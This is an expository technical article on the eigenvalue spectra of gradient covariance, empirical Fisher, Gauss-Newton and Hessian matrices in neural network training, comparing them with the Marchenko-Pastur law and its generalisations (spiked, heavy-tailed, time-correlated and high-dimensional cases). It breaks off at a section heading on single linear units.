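# Gradient covariance and Fisher spectra in neural network training, and whether they follow the Marchenko-Pastur law

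## The matrices, their eigenvalues and the Marchenko-Pastur law

The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, is a theorem of random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. It gives the distribution of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from data whose coordinates are independent and have the same variance. Statisticians use it as a baseline because if the eigenvalues of a real dataset depart from the Marchenko-Pastur curve, the data are not noise of this kind.

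Training a neural network adjusts its many numerical parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, the training algorithm takes a small random sample of the training examples and computes a gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter. The gradient varies with the sample, and this variation might be noise. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) that the gradients' covariance matrix would have if the gradients were pure noise. Spectra measured in real networks mostly do not follow this law. For example, *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports spectra that fall off as a power law in small image classifiers.

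Researchers have put this question to several different matrices, some of which share a name, so the definitions matter.

### Gradients, their noise and their covariance

Suppose a network has $p$ parameters, collected in a vector $\theta$, and $N$ training examples. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, the per-example gradient $g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$ is a vector of $p$ numbers. The full gradient $\bar g$ is the average of all $N$ per-example gradients. Computing it at every step would take too much computation, so the training algorithm averages over a minibatch of $B$ randomly chosen examples instead. The gradient noise is the minibatch gradient minus $\bar g$.

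Two matrices describe how the per-example gradients scatter:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i - \bar g)(g_i - \bar g)^\top, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top = C + \bar g \bar g^\top .$$

$C$ is the gradient covariance and $M$ is the gradient second moment. For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top C v$ is the variance of the gradients along $v$. The top eigenvector of $C$ is the direction in which the gradients vary most, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. If the algorithm draws its $B$ examples independently, the minibatch gradient has covariance $C/B$, so a larger batch shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor.

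$M$ and $C$ differ by a rank-one matrix. By eigenvalue interlacing, adding the mean back can therefore move at most one eigenvalue above the largest eigenvalue of $C$, and every other eigenvalue stays between its old value and the next larger eigenvalue of $C$. This fits the observation of Xie and colleagues that the two matrices have nearly the same spectra on logarithmic axes. The means of subgroups can matter more. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) studied a closely related second moment, built from derivatives of a classifier's outputs instead of its loss, and traced its largest eigenvalues to averages within each class. There is one such average per class, so subtracting one overall mean would leave most of them in place.

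### Fisher, empirical Fisher, Gauss-Newton and Hessian

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, or how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Curvature differs from the scatter of gradients, although much of the literature treats one as a substitute for the other. The Fisher information matrix links the two.

Many networks output a probability distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over possible labels $y$ for an input $x$, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct label. The Fisher information matrix is

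$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x_i)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i)^\top\right].$$

The expectation is over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Replacing the random $y$ with the dataset's label $y_i$ gives the empirical Fisher, which for this loss equals the second moment $M$.

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is one of two terms in the Hessian $H$ of the loss. The loss is a function of the network's outputs, which are functions of the parameters, so differentiating it twice with the chain rule gives $H = G + R$. $G$ contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, carried back to the parameters through the network's first derivatives. $R$ contains the network's second derivatives, each multiplied by a residual, which for squared error is prediction minus target.

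$F$ and $G$ coincide for the usual losses, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss of a softmax classifier (one that turns its outputs into class probabilities), because the curvature of these losses with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label, so averaging over labels changes nothing. $G$ approaches $H$ as the residuals shrink, and equals it when the network fits every example perfectly. Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, warns that zero training error is not enough for this equality. A classifier can rank the correct label first on every example and still give it a probability below one, which leaves a residual.

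Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) pointed out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not an estimate of $F$ from data, because it uses the dataset's labels instead of labels drawn from the model's distribution. The two matrices converge at the minimum of the loss, but only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data for its capacity. Large networks usually don't meet the second condition, since they can fit their training labels almost perfectly.

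Squared error shows what goes wrong. With residual $r_i$ on example $i$ and network output $f_i$, the two matrices are

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^2\, \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top .$$

If every residual is 0.1, the empirical Fisher $M$ is the Fisher $F$ divided by 100. If the residuals differ, the two matrices are generally not proportional, because badly fitted examples dominate $M$ while $F$ weights all examples equally. As the residuals go to zero, $M$ vanishes, while $F$ and $H$ approach a common matrix that is generally not zero. Kunstner and colleagues used $M$ and $F$ to rescale gradient descent steps on small linear problems, and on one regression dataset the two resulting steps pointed in almost opposite directions. They suggested that "empirical Fisher" may be a "fateful historical misnomer" for the second moment of the gradient,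 and that the matrix may be useful in practice for the information it contains about noise.

That suggestion is useful for interpreting measured spectra. A spectrum of $M$ or $C$ is evidence about gradient noise, while a spectrum of $F$, $G$ or $H$ is evidence about curvature. Neither kind can be substituted for the other without a check. Xie and colleagues found that the top eigenvalues of the covariance and the Hessian sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, even near a minimum.

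Authors use the names of these matrices inconsistently. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, complained that people often call the empirical Fisher "the Fisher", or even "the Gauss-Newton matrix". Authors closer to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix $F$ above, because it averages over the inputs in a dataset rather than over all possible inputs. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, follow that usage, and their "empirical" matrix does not use the training labels.

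| Matrix | What it averages over the $N$ examples | Labels that enter | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient covariance $C$ | Outer products of loss gradients, mean subtracted | Dataset | $N-1$ |
| Gradient second moment $M$ (empirical Fisher) | Outer products of loss gradients | Dataset | $N$ |
| Fisher matrix $F$ | Outer products of log-likelihood gradients | Drawn from the model | $N$ times the number of outputs |
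| Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ | Curvature of the loss in the outputs, carried back to the parameters | None, for the usual losses | $N$ times the number of outputs |
| Hessian $H$ | Second derivatives of the loss | Dataset | $p$ |

### Why most of the eigenvalues are zero

The last column of the table has a large practical effect. Let $A$ be the $p$-by-$n$ matrix whose columns are $n$ gradients, either all $N$ or a sample of them, each divided by $\sqrt n$. The second moment of these gradients is the $p$-by-$p$ matrix $AA^\top$. Multiplying any vector by this matrix gives a linear combination of the $n$ gradients, so at most $n$ of its $p$ eigenvalues are nonzero. Subtracting the mean gradient first lowers this limit to $n-1$, because the centred gradients add up to zero. With a hundred million parameters and a thousand gradients, at least 99,999,000 eigenvalues are zero whatever the network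 has learned.

The remaining eigenvalues are easy to find. The Gram matrix $K = A^\top A$ is only $n$ by $n$, and its entries are the inner products of pairs of gradients divided by $n$. Suppose $u$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda \neq 0$, so that $A^\top A u = \lambda u$. Multiply both sides by $A$:

$$AA^\top (Au) = \lambda (Au).$$

So $Au$ is an eigenvector of the big matrix with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be the zero vector, because its squared length is $\lambda$ times that of $u$. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

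A small example has $p = 3$ and two gradients, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Each has squared length 2 and their inner product is 1, so the Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The 3-by-3 second moment has eigenvalues 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The eigenvectors for 1.5 and 0.5 are the sum and the difference of the gradients, respectively.

Nearly every exact spectrum for a large network depends on this identity. *ViViT* (Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig, 2021) uses it to compute the full Gauss-Newton spectrum of a minibatch from a Gram matrix whose side is the number of examples times the number of classes. It also recovers the eigenvectors by dividing $Au$ by $\sqrt\lambda$. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) applies the identity to windows of ten successive parameter changes in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, so the Gram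 matrix has 100 entries instead of the roughly $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ in the full covariance. Karakida and colleagues use the same identity to connect the Fisher matrix with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between output gradients that is used to describe how very wide networks train. For squared error, the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to scaling conventions.

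### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Now let the data be noise. Fill a $p$-by-$n$ matrix $X$ with independent random numbers that all have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, treat each column as one observation, and form the sample covariance $S = XX^\top / n$. The true covariance is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so every true eigenvalue equals $\sigma^2$. Let $p$ and $n$ both grow while their ratio $p/n$ approaches a fixed number $q$, the aspect ratio. The histogram of the eigenvalues of $S$ then settles on the density

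$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi \sigma^2 q \lambda} \quad \text{for } \lambda_- \le \lambda \le \lambda_+, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt q\right)^2,$$

and is zero outside these two edges, with one exception. When $q$ is greater than 1, a fraction $1 - 1/q$ of the eigenvalues sits exactly at zero. This is the rank limit again, since $1 - 1/q$ is the same number as $(p-n)/p$.

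The noise need not be Gaussian. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) gives the theorem for independent, identically distributed entries with a finite fourth moment. The bulk of the spectrum needs only a finite variance; the fourth moment keeps the largest eigenvalue from exceeding the upper edge in the limit. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) formulates the convergence as weak convergence with probability one, which means that the proportion of eigenvalues in any interval approaches the area under the curve there. Ten eigenvalues in a million have almost no effect on these proportions, so a spectrum can obey the law in this sense and still have outliers, which are isolated eigenvalues beyond the edge.

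With 200 dimensions, 1,000 samples and unit variance, $q = 0.2$ and $\sqrt{q} \approx 0.447$, so the edges are $0.553^2 \approx 0.31$ and $1.447^2 \approx 2.09$. The largest sample eigenvalue is nearly seven times the smallest, even though every true eigenvalue is 1. Someone who plotted this spectrum without knowing its origin might well report that a few directions are important and many are not.

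The eigenvalues spread out because the sample itself determines the eigenvectors. In a direction fixed in advance, a thousand Gaussian samples would estimate the true variance of 1 with a standard error of about 0.045. The top eigenvector, however, is the direction with the most variance in this sample, and a 200-dimensional space has enough directions to choose from that the largest variance reaches 2.09. More samples narrow the range, but slowly. The figures below keep the 200 dimensions and the unit variance.

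| Samples | Aspect ratio $q$ | Lower edge | Upper edge | Eigenvalues at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 2.09 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 150 |

(Some authors define the aspect ratio the other way up, as samples over dimensions. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) points to one such literature, where a "large" ratio means what is here a small $q$.)

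Neural networks have values of $q$ far beyond the bottom row of the table. For ten vectors in the 124 million dimensions of GPT-2, $q$ is about 12 million, and the two edges lie within roughly a tenth of a percent of each other. This is because independent random vectors in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular and equal in length, which makes their Gram matrix almost a multiple of the identity. Here the law predicts a block of zero eigenvalues, a wide gap, and a tight cluster of nearly equal non-zero eigenvalues, so any visible spread within that cluster is a departure from the law.

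Real gradients don't satisfy the law's assumptions that entries are independent and have equal variance. In a fully connected layer, the derivative of an output with respect to the weight joining input unit $j$ to output unit $i$ is a product $\delta_i h_j$, where $h_j$ is the activity of the input unit and $\delta_i$ is a signal passed back from later layers. A layer with a thousand units on each side has a million weights, but for one example all million derivatives are computed from two thousand numbers, so they can't be independent. Their variances also differ, because a unit that is seldom active contributes small derivatives most of the time.

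Granziol gives the best argument for comparing network spectra with the Marchenko-Pastur law. Eugene Wigner modelled heavy atomic nuclei with matrices of independent random numbers. The interactions in a nucleus are not independent or random, but the model still matched the spacing of the energy levels. The interactions were strong but did not affect the overall statistics. The same might have been true of neural networks, and only measurement could show whether it was.

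The Marchenko-Pastur law describes white noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others follows a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law with a different shape, so a poor fit to the plain law rules out only white noise. A real signal can still be present when the fit is good, because a signal direction too weak to pass a threshold, the BBP transition, produces no outlier and stays hidden in the bulk.

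### Three objects that share the name "gradient spectrum"

Covariance across examples is the matrix $C$ defined above. To measure it, researchers freeze the weights and vary the data. Xie and colleagues did so with thousands of minibatch gradients from one fixed network. They call the columns of their data matrix iterations, although no training happens between columns. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) took a single weight matrix in a language model and computed its gradient separately for each of a set of held-out text sequences, so one sample is a whole sequence rather than a token. They flattened each gradient into a row and stacked the rows. They did not subtract the mean, so the squared singular values of the stack, divided by the number of sequences, are the eigenvalues of a second moment rather than a covariance.

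Covariance across training steps is measured while the weights change. Xu subtracted each saved copy of the parameters from the next one, stacked ten or more consecutive differences, and compared the resulting spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur prediction. These differences come from parameter updates rather than gradients. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) defines an update as the learning rate times the optimiser's output, which depends on the current gradient and the optimiser's stored state. Optimisers such as Adam store running averages of past gradients and rescale each coordinate, so neighbouring updates share past gradients and their noise differs from the original minibatch noise. Xu's copies were also 200 steps apart, so each difference is the sum of 200 updates. Such a spectrum mixes sampling noise with the steady drift of training. Independence between samples is a reasonable assumption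 for separate examples at fixed weights, but it is doubtful here.

The layer gradient matrix is the gradient for one weight matrix, with a row for each output unit and a column for each input unit. Interest in its singular values has grown with Muon, an optimiser that acts on the singular values of each layer's momentum, a running average of gradients. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that momentum matrices in a 2.8-billion-parameter model have one dominant singular value, often ten or more times larger than the others, which cluster near zero. The law applies to such a matrix too, but $q$ now depends on the shape of the layer because there is no collection of samples. If the entries were independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the largest singular value of a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns would be close to $\sigma(\sqrt a + \sqrt b)$. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral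 Shaping?* (2026) uses an edge of this kind as a reference level but cautions that it does not separate signal from noise exactly.

These spectra can differ completely for the same network. Suppose a layer has as many inputs as outputs, and every example produces the same gradient, the identity matrix. The covariance across examples is zero because the gradients don't vary, while the singular values of the layer gradient all equal 1. If plain gradient descent then took several equal steps using this gradient, the uncentred matrix of updates would have exactly one non-zero eigenvalue.

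In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) studied weights rather than gradients, comparing the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where $W$ is a trained layer's weight matrix, with the Marchenko-Pastur law. They found a reasonable match in small or older networks and heavy tails in most modern ones. Trained weights combine a random initialization with all the updates made since, so neither finding settles how the gradients are distributed at any one moment.

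## What random matrix theory predicts when gradients are not white noise

The plain Marchenko-Pastur law assumes that the entries of the data matrix have the same finite variance and are independent, both within and across samples. Gradients can break any of these assumptions. Random matrix theory predicts a spectrum for each kind of failure, but these spectra often look alike, so a misfit to the plain law is not enough to determine which assumption failed.

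### Unequal variances

If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, its true covariance $\Sigma$ has unequal eigenvalues. Each sample is then $\Sigma^{1/2}x$, where $x$ has independent entries with variance 1. As the dimension and the number of samples grow at a fixed aspect ratio $q$, the distribution of the sample eigenvalues still converges to a definite limit, the generalised Marchenko-Pastur law, which depends only on $q$ and on $H$, the distribution of the true eigenvalues.

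For most choices of $H$ the curve has no explicit formula, but it always solves an equation. Dobriban (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices*, gives the form due to Jack Silverstein:

$$-\frac{1}{v(z)} = z - q\int \frac{t\, dH(t)}{1 + t\,v(z)} .$$

The unknown $v(z)$ is the Stieltjes transform of the Gram matrix's spectrum: the average of $1/(\lambda - z)$ over the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda$, where $z$ is a complex number. As $z$ approaches a positive real number $x$ from the upper half-plane, the imaginary part of $v(z)$, divided by $\pi q$, approaches the density of sample eigenvalues at $x$. If every true eigenvalue equals $\sigma^2$, the equation is quadratic in $v$, and its solution contains the same square root as the plain Marchenko-Pastur law.

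Finding the edges takes less work. Substituting $v = -1/\ell$ and solving for $z$ gives, for a true spectrum with a fraction $w_i$ of its eigenvalues at $t_i$,

$$\psi(\ell) = \ell + q \sum_i \frac{w_i t_i\, \ell}{\ell - t_i} .$$

Silverstein and Choi proved that wherever $\psi$ rises, its values fall in the empty parts of the axis. The edges are therefore at the turning points of $\psi$, where

$$q \sum_i \frac{w_i t_i^2}{(\ell - t_i)^2} = 1 .$$

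For white noise with unit variance, $\psi$ has turning points at $\ell = 1 \pm \sqrt q$. Its values there are $(1 \pm \sqrt q)^2$, the two edges of the standard Marchenko-Pastur law.

In one of Dobriban's test problems, half the true eigenvalues are 1, half are 8, and $q = 0.5$. The edge equation has four solutions, and the sample spectrum splits into two humps, from 0.13 to 1.76 and from 2.33 to 18.3. The spectrum of white noise with the same average variance, 4.5, would fill a single interval from 0.39 to 13.1. Once $q$ exceeds 0.784 (fewer than about 1.3 samples per dimension), the humps merge into one wide bulk, and the presence of only two true variances cannot be inferred from its outline.

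The width of the sample spectrum has two sources, which simply add. If $\mu$ is the mean of the true eigenvalues, then

$$\text{variance of sample eigenvalues} = \text{variance of true eigenvalues} + q\mu^2 .$$

In the example the true differences contribute 12.25 and sampling contributes about 10.1. Collecting more samples reduces only the sampling term.

*On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013) notes that the plain Marchenko-Pastur law appears only when the true covariance is a multiple of the identity. A handful of exceptional eigenvalues does not change this. A spectrum that does not fit the plain law may therefore still fit the generalised one.

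The generalised law is hard to reject from a single sample spectrum, because $H$ can take almost any shape. Estimating $H$ from the sample spectrum is also hard. *Estimation of Population Linear Spectral Statistics by Marchenko–Pastur Inversion* (2025) constructs two true spectra, one close to uniform between 0.5 and 1 and the other concentrated on separate points, whose sample spectra are very similar. The example suggests that the error in estimating the whole of $H$ may not in general shrink much faster than $1/\log n$. At that rate, going from a thousand samples to a million would only halve the error. Measuring the same gradients at several sample sizes is a better test of the law, because a single $H$ must then fit all the sample spectra.

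### A few strong directions

Gradients might contain a real signal in a few directions on top of white noise. The standard description of this is the spiked model, in which all true eigenvalues equal 1 except a fixed number of larger or smaller ones. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) credits the model to Johnstone in 2001 and the discovery of its phase transition, now called the BBP transition, to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché in 2005.

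Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out where the sample eigenvalues go, for Gaussian data and for any other entries with a finite fourth moment. The bulk keeps its plain Marchenko-Pastur shape. With one exceptional true eigenvalue $\ell > 1$, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches

$$\begin{cases} (1+\sqrt q)^2 & \text{if } \ell \le 1 + \sqrt q, \\[4pt] \ell + \dfrac{q\,\ell}{\ell - 1} & \text{if } \ell > 1 + \sqrt q. \end{cases}$$

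The lower line is $\psi(\ell)$ for white noise, and the threshold is the turning point of $\psi$, so the same function gives the positions of both the edges and the outliers.

With $q = 0.2$, the threshold is about 1.45 and the edge is at 2.09. A direction with a true eigenvalue of 3 produces an outlier at $3 + 0.2 \times 3/2 = 3.3$, which overstates the true variance by 10% because some of the noise in the sample lines up with the signal. A direction with a true eigenvalue of 1.4 produces no outlier, even though it has 40% more variance than the noise. With fewer samples, the threshold rises. In 200 dimensions with 50 samples, $q = 4$ and the threshold is 3, so the direction with eigenvalue 3 no longer produces an outlier.

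Baik and Silverstein checked the formula by simulation with 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 samples and three exceptional eigenvalues of 0.1, 3 and 4. It predicts outliers at 0.044, 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 0.044, 3.78 and 4.59, and data with entries of ±1 gave 0.046, 3.76 and 4.67. The outlier near zero, below the bulk, comes from a direction with unusually little variance. Such low outliers exist only when $q < 1$, so these directions produce no outliers among the non-zero eigenvalues when there are more dimensions than samples, as with the gradients of nearly every network.

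The spiked model assumes that the number of strong directions stays fixed as the matrix grows and that the signal is independent of the noise. Both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. One mean gradient per class gives few strong directions when there are ten classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which may exceed the number of gradients in the sample. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, point out that independence fails in trained weight matrices, where the learned directions depend on the random initial weights, and they derive a corrected condition for outliers. Their theory of a fixed bulk plus a few outliers matched wide image classifiers trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. For ImageNet classification and language modelling, which have many outputs, training reshaped the whole bulk. These results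 concern weights, but they give reason to doubt that a gradient spectrum must divide neatly into noise below an edge and signal above it.

### Entries with infinite variance

Noise can also contain occasional very large values. Suppose the probability that an entry exceeds $u$ in size falls roughly as $u^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite and no form of the Marchenko-Pastur law applies. Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet (2008), in *Spectral measure of heavy tailed band and covariance random matrices*, proved that the sample spectrum still converges to a fixed curve if the data are divided by a scale that grows faster than usual, roughly as the matrix size to the power $1/\alpha$.

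This curve has no upper edge, and its density at large eigenvalues $t$ falls as $t^{-1-\alpha/2}$. It also has no gap above zero, while the plain Marchenko-Pastur law has one whenever $q$ differs from 1. The fraction of eigenvalues above $t$ falls as $t^{-\alpha/2}$, so the $k$-th largest eigenvalue falls as $k^{-2/\alpha}$ and plots as a straight line on log-log axes. The exponent $s = 2/\alpha$ is 1.33 when $\alpha = 1.5$, and it always exceeds 1 in this limit.

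The tail of the spectrum comes from individual extreme entries. A single huge entry $x$ adds an amount proportional to $x^2$ to the covariance along its own coordinate, and the probability that $x^2$ exceeds $t$ falls as $t^{-\alpha/2}$, the same rate as the spectrum. The largest eigenvalues therefore don't indicate special directions. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (De Sa, Ahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a related theorem of Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché that the top eigenvalues of heavy-tailed matrices scatter like independent rare events instead of crowding at an edge.

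When the tail exponent $\alpha$ is between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, so the bulk of the spectrum follows the standard Marchenko-Pastur law, but noise alone can produce outlier eigenvalues.

Heavy-tailed limits can describe real gradients only approximately. The gradients of a finite dataset have finite variance, so a power-law tail has to stop somewhere. The theorem also assumes independent entries, but an unusual training example tends to enlarge many coordinates of its gradient at once.

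### Samples correlated over time

Gradients and updates from successive training steps are not independent samples. Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, treats the case where the coordinates are independent of each other and all have the same variance, but each coordinate is correlated with its own past. If $g(\omega)$ is the power spectrum of one coordinate, which describes how its variance is divided among slow and fast fluctuations, the Stieltjes transform $m$ of the limiting sample spectrum solves

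$$z = -\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \frac{d\omega}{q\,m + 1/g(\omega)} .$$

For uncorrelated samples, $g$ is constant and the equation reduces to the plain Marchenko-Pastur law. When samples are correlated, $g$ varies and widens the spectrum, much as unequal variances do.

Yao computed some examples at $q = 0.2$. If each value is 0.4 times the previous one plus fresh noise of unit variance, the spectrum runs from 0.31 to 2.88. The process has a variance of 1.19, and dividing by it gives a range of 0.26 to 2.42, compared with 0.31 to 2.09 for independent samples. The curve keeps a similar shape, so the spectrum of correlated samples could be mistaken for that of fewer independent ones. A thousand of these correlated samples give about the same eigenvalue variance as 720 independent ones. A more strongly correlated example, with a coefficient of 0.8 and some carry-over of the previous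 noise, has a range of 0.13 to 3.62 after the same scaling.

*On the Marčenko-Pastur law for linear time series* (2013) gives a single law for processes that are correlated both across dimensions and over time. As with the plain generalised law, the extra freedom makes a measured spectrum easier to fit, so we learn less from a good fit.

Correlation is most extreme when the samples are sums of all earlier noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They took the covariance of the positions and showed that, for a long walk in a much higher dimension, the $k$-th largest eigenvalue holds a fraction

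$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the total variance. The top eigenvalue holds 61%, and the top twelve together hold 95%. On log-log axes this is a straight line with exponent 2, although every step was pure noise and no direction was preferred. Adding momentum leaves the limit unchanged. Pulling the walk towards a fixed point flattens the top of the spectrum, and in the limit of the strongest pull the positions become independent samples again.

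This result calls for caution with saved copies of a network's parameters, because each copy accumulates all earlier updates. Taking differences between copies removes the accumulation, which matters for the tests on parameter updates in language models, but it does not remove shorter correlations. For example, if an optimiser with a momentum coefficient of 0.9 receives only white noise in a very high dimension, the Gram matrix of ten successive momentum vectors has entries close to a constant times $0.9^{|i-j|}$, and its top eigenvalue accounts for more than 70% of the sum of its eigenvalues.

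### Far more parameters than samples

When parameters far outnumber samples, white noise gives nearly equal non-zero eigenvalues, as in the GPT-2 example earlier. *Testing the Sphericity of a covariance matrix* (2015) gives their distribution in the limit $p/n \to \infty$. Dividing the eigenvalues by their centre, $\sigma^2 p/n$, subtracting 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt{p/n}$ gives values that follow a semicircle distribution between $-2$ and $2$. This distribution has a standard deviation of 1, so the relative spread of the eigenvalues is $\sqrt{n/p}$, or about 0.03% for ten samples in GPT-2's 124 million dimensions.

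Unequal variances change this number, and the Gram matrix shows how. Let the noise be Gaussian with true variances $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_p$ along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and let $z_{ia}$ be independent standard normal numbers. Before division by $n$, the inner product of samples $i$ and $j$ is

$$K_{ij} = \sum_{a=1}^p \tau_a z_{ia} z_{ja} .$$

On the diagonal, its mean is $\sum_a \tau_a = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and its variance is $2\sum_a \tau_a^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$. Off the diagonal, its mean is zero and its variance is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$. The Gram matrix is therefore $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ times the identity plus a symmetric matrix of random numbers with typical size $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}$. The eigenvalues of such an $n$-by-$n$ random matrix spread over about $\pm 2\sqrt{n \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}$. Dividing their standard deviation by the centre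 gives

$$\text{relative spread} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}, \qquad d = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2} .$$

The effective dimension $d$ equals $p$ when all variances are equal, and $r$ when $r$ directions share all the variance equally. The typical cosine between two independent samples is about $1/\sqrt d$. Qiu, Li and Yao (2021), in *Asymptotic normality for eigenvalue statistics of a general sample covariance matrix*, give the corresponding theorem, in which the sample eigenvalues follow a semicircle centred on $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ with scale $\sqrt{n\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}$. The theorem allows non-Gaussian data but requires the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ to stay bounded as $p$ grows.

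*Spectral Edge Dynamics* derives the same dependence on $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2/(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2$ for windows of about ten updates. It assumes that, for a model with $10^8$ parameters, noise passing through Adam has an effective dimension of about $10^4$. The relative spread would then be about 3%, a hundred times the white-noise value but still small.

A power-law covariance lowers the effective dimension much further. Suppose there are $10^8$ parameters and the $k$-th largest true eigenvalue is $k^{-s}$. The effective dimension is about 21 million for $s = 0.5$, about 220 for $s = 1$, and below 6 for $s = 1.5$. For a thousand gradients with $s = 1$, the formula gives a relative spread of 2.1, which is too large for the formula to be valid. The Gram matrix is then far from a multiple of the identity, and the top sample eigenvalues roughly follow the true ones. Sampling adds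 a small, slowly varying amount to each eigenvalue. In this example, that amount exceeds the true eigenvalue after several dozen ranks, so the sample spectrum flattens there even though the true spectrum continues as a power law.

When $q$ is very large, a direction needs a substantial share of all the variance to produce a visible outlier, far more than it needs to pass the BBP threshold. For ten samples in 124 million dimensions with unit noise variance, the BBP formula puts the threshold near 3,500, or about 0.003% of the total noise variance. A direction just past that threshold would raise the top eigenvalue imperceptibly. To double the top eigenvalue, a direction needs a variance of about $p/n$, which for ten samples is one tenth of the total noise variance.

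Unequal sample lengths affect the spectrum even more directly. Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem of Wang and Paul for samples with different scales. In the limit of many dimensions, the non-zero eigenvalues approach the squared lengths of the samples, up to a common factor. If gradient lengths follow a power law across training examples, so does the spectrum, even if the gradients point in random directions. Rescaling every gradient to the same length removes this effect.

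### One pattern, several causes

A straight line on log-log axes can come from a power-law true covariance, infinite-variance entries, accumulated noise or unequal gradient lengths. De Sa and colleagues add that when $q = 1$, white noise also has a power law among its smallest eigenvalues, since the fraction below a small value $\lambda$ grows as $\sqrt\lambda$. A power-law fit to real gradients therefore does not identify the cause without further evidence. The table lists the main candidate causes of each pattern, with a measurement that would help to distinguish them.

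| Pattern among the non-zero eigenvalues | Possible causes | Helpful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Wide bulk | White noise with $q$ near 1; unequal true variances; correlated samples; unequal gradient lengths | Add independent samples: the width due to sampling shrinks, while the width due to unequal true variances remains |
| Outliers above the edge | A direction past the BBP threshold; a mean that nobody subtracted; entries with an infinite fourth moment; one very long gradient; momentum | Repeat with fresh samples: a persistent direction returns, while one caused by a single extreme value does not |
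| Straight line on log-log axes | Power-law true covariance; entries with infinite variance; power-law gradient lengths; accumulated noise | Rescale gradients to equal length, and compare separate examples at fixed weights instead of successive positions |

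## Exact Fisher spectra for networks with one hidden layer and random weights

Theorists can calculate some Fisher spectra exactly by replacing the data, the weights or both with random numbers. For a single linear unit, the spectrum follows the standard Marchenko-Pastur law. Adding a hidden layer changes the spectrum, even when all the inputs and weights are white noise, because the network multiplies them together in a fixed pattern.

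### A single linear unit

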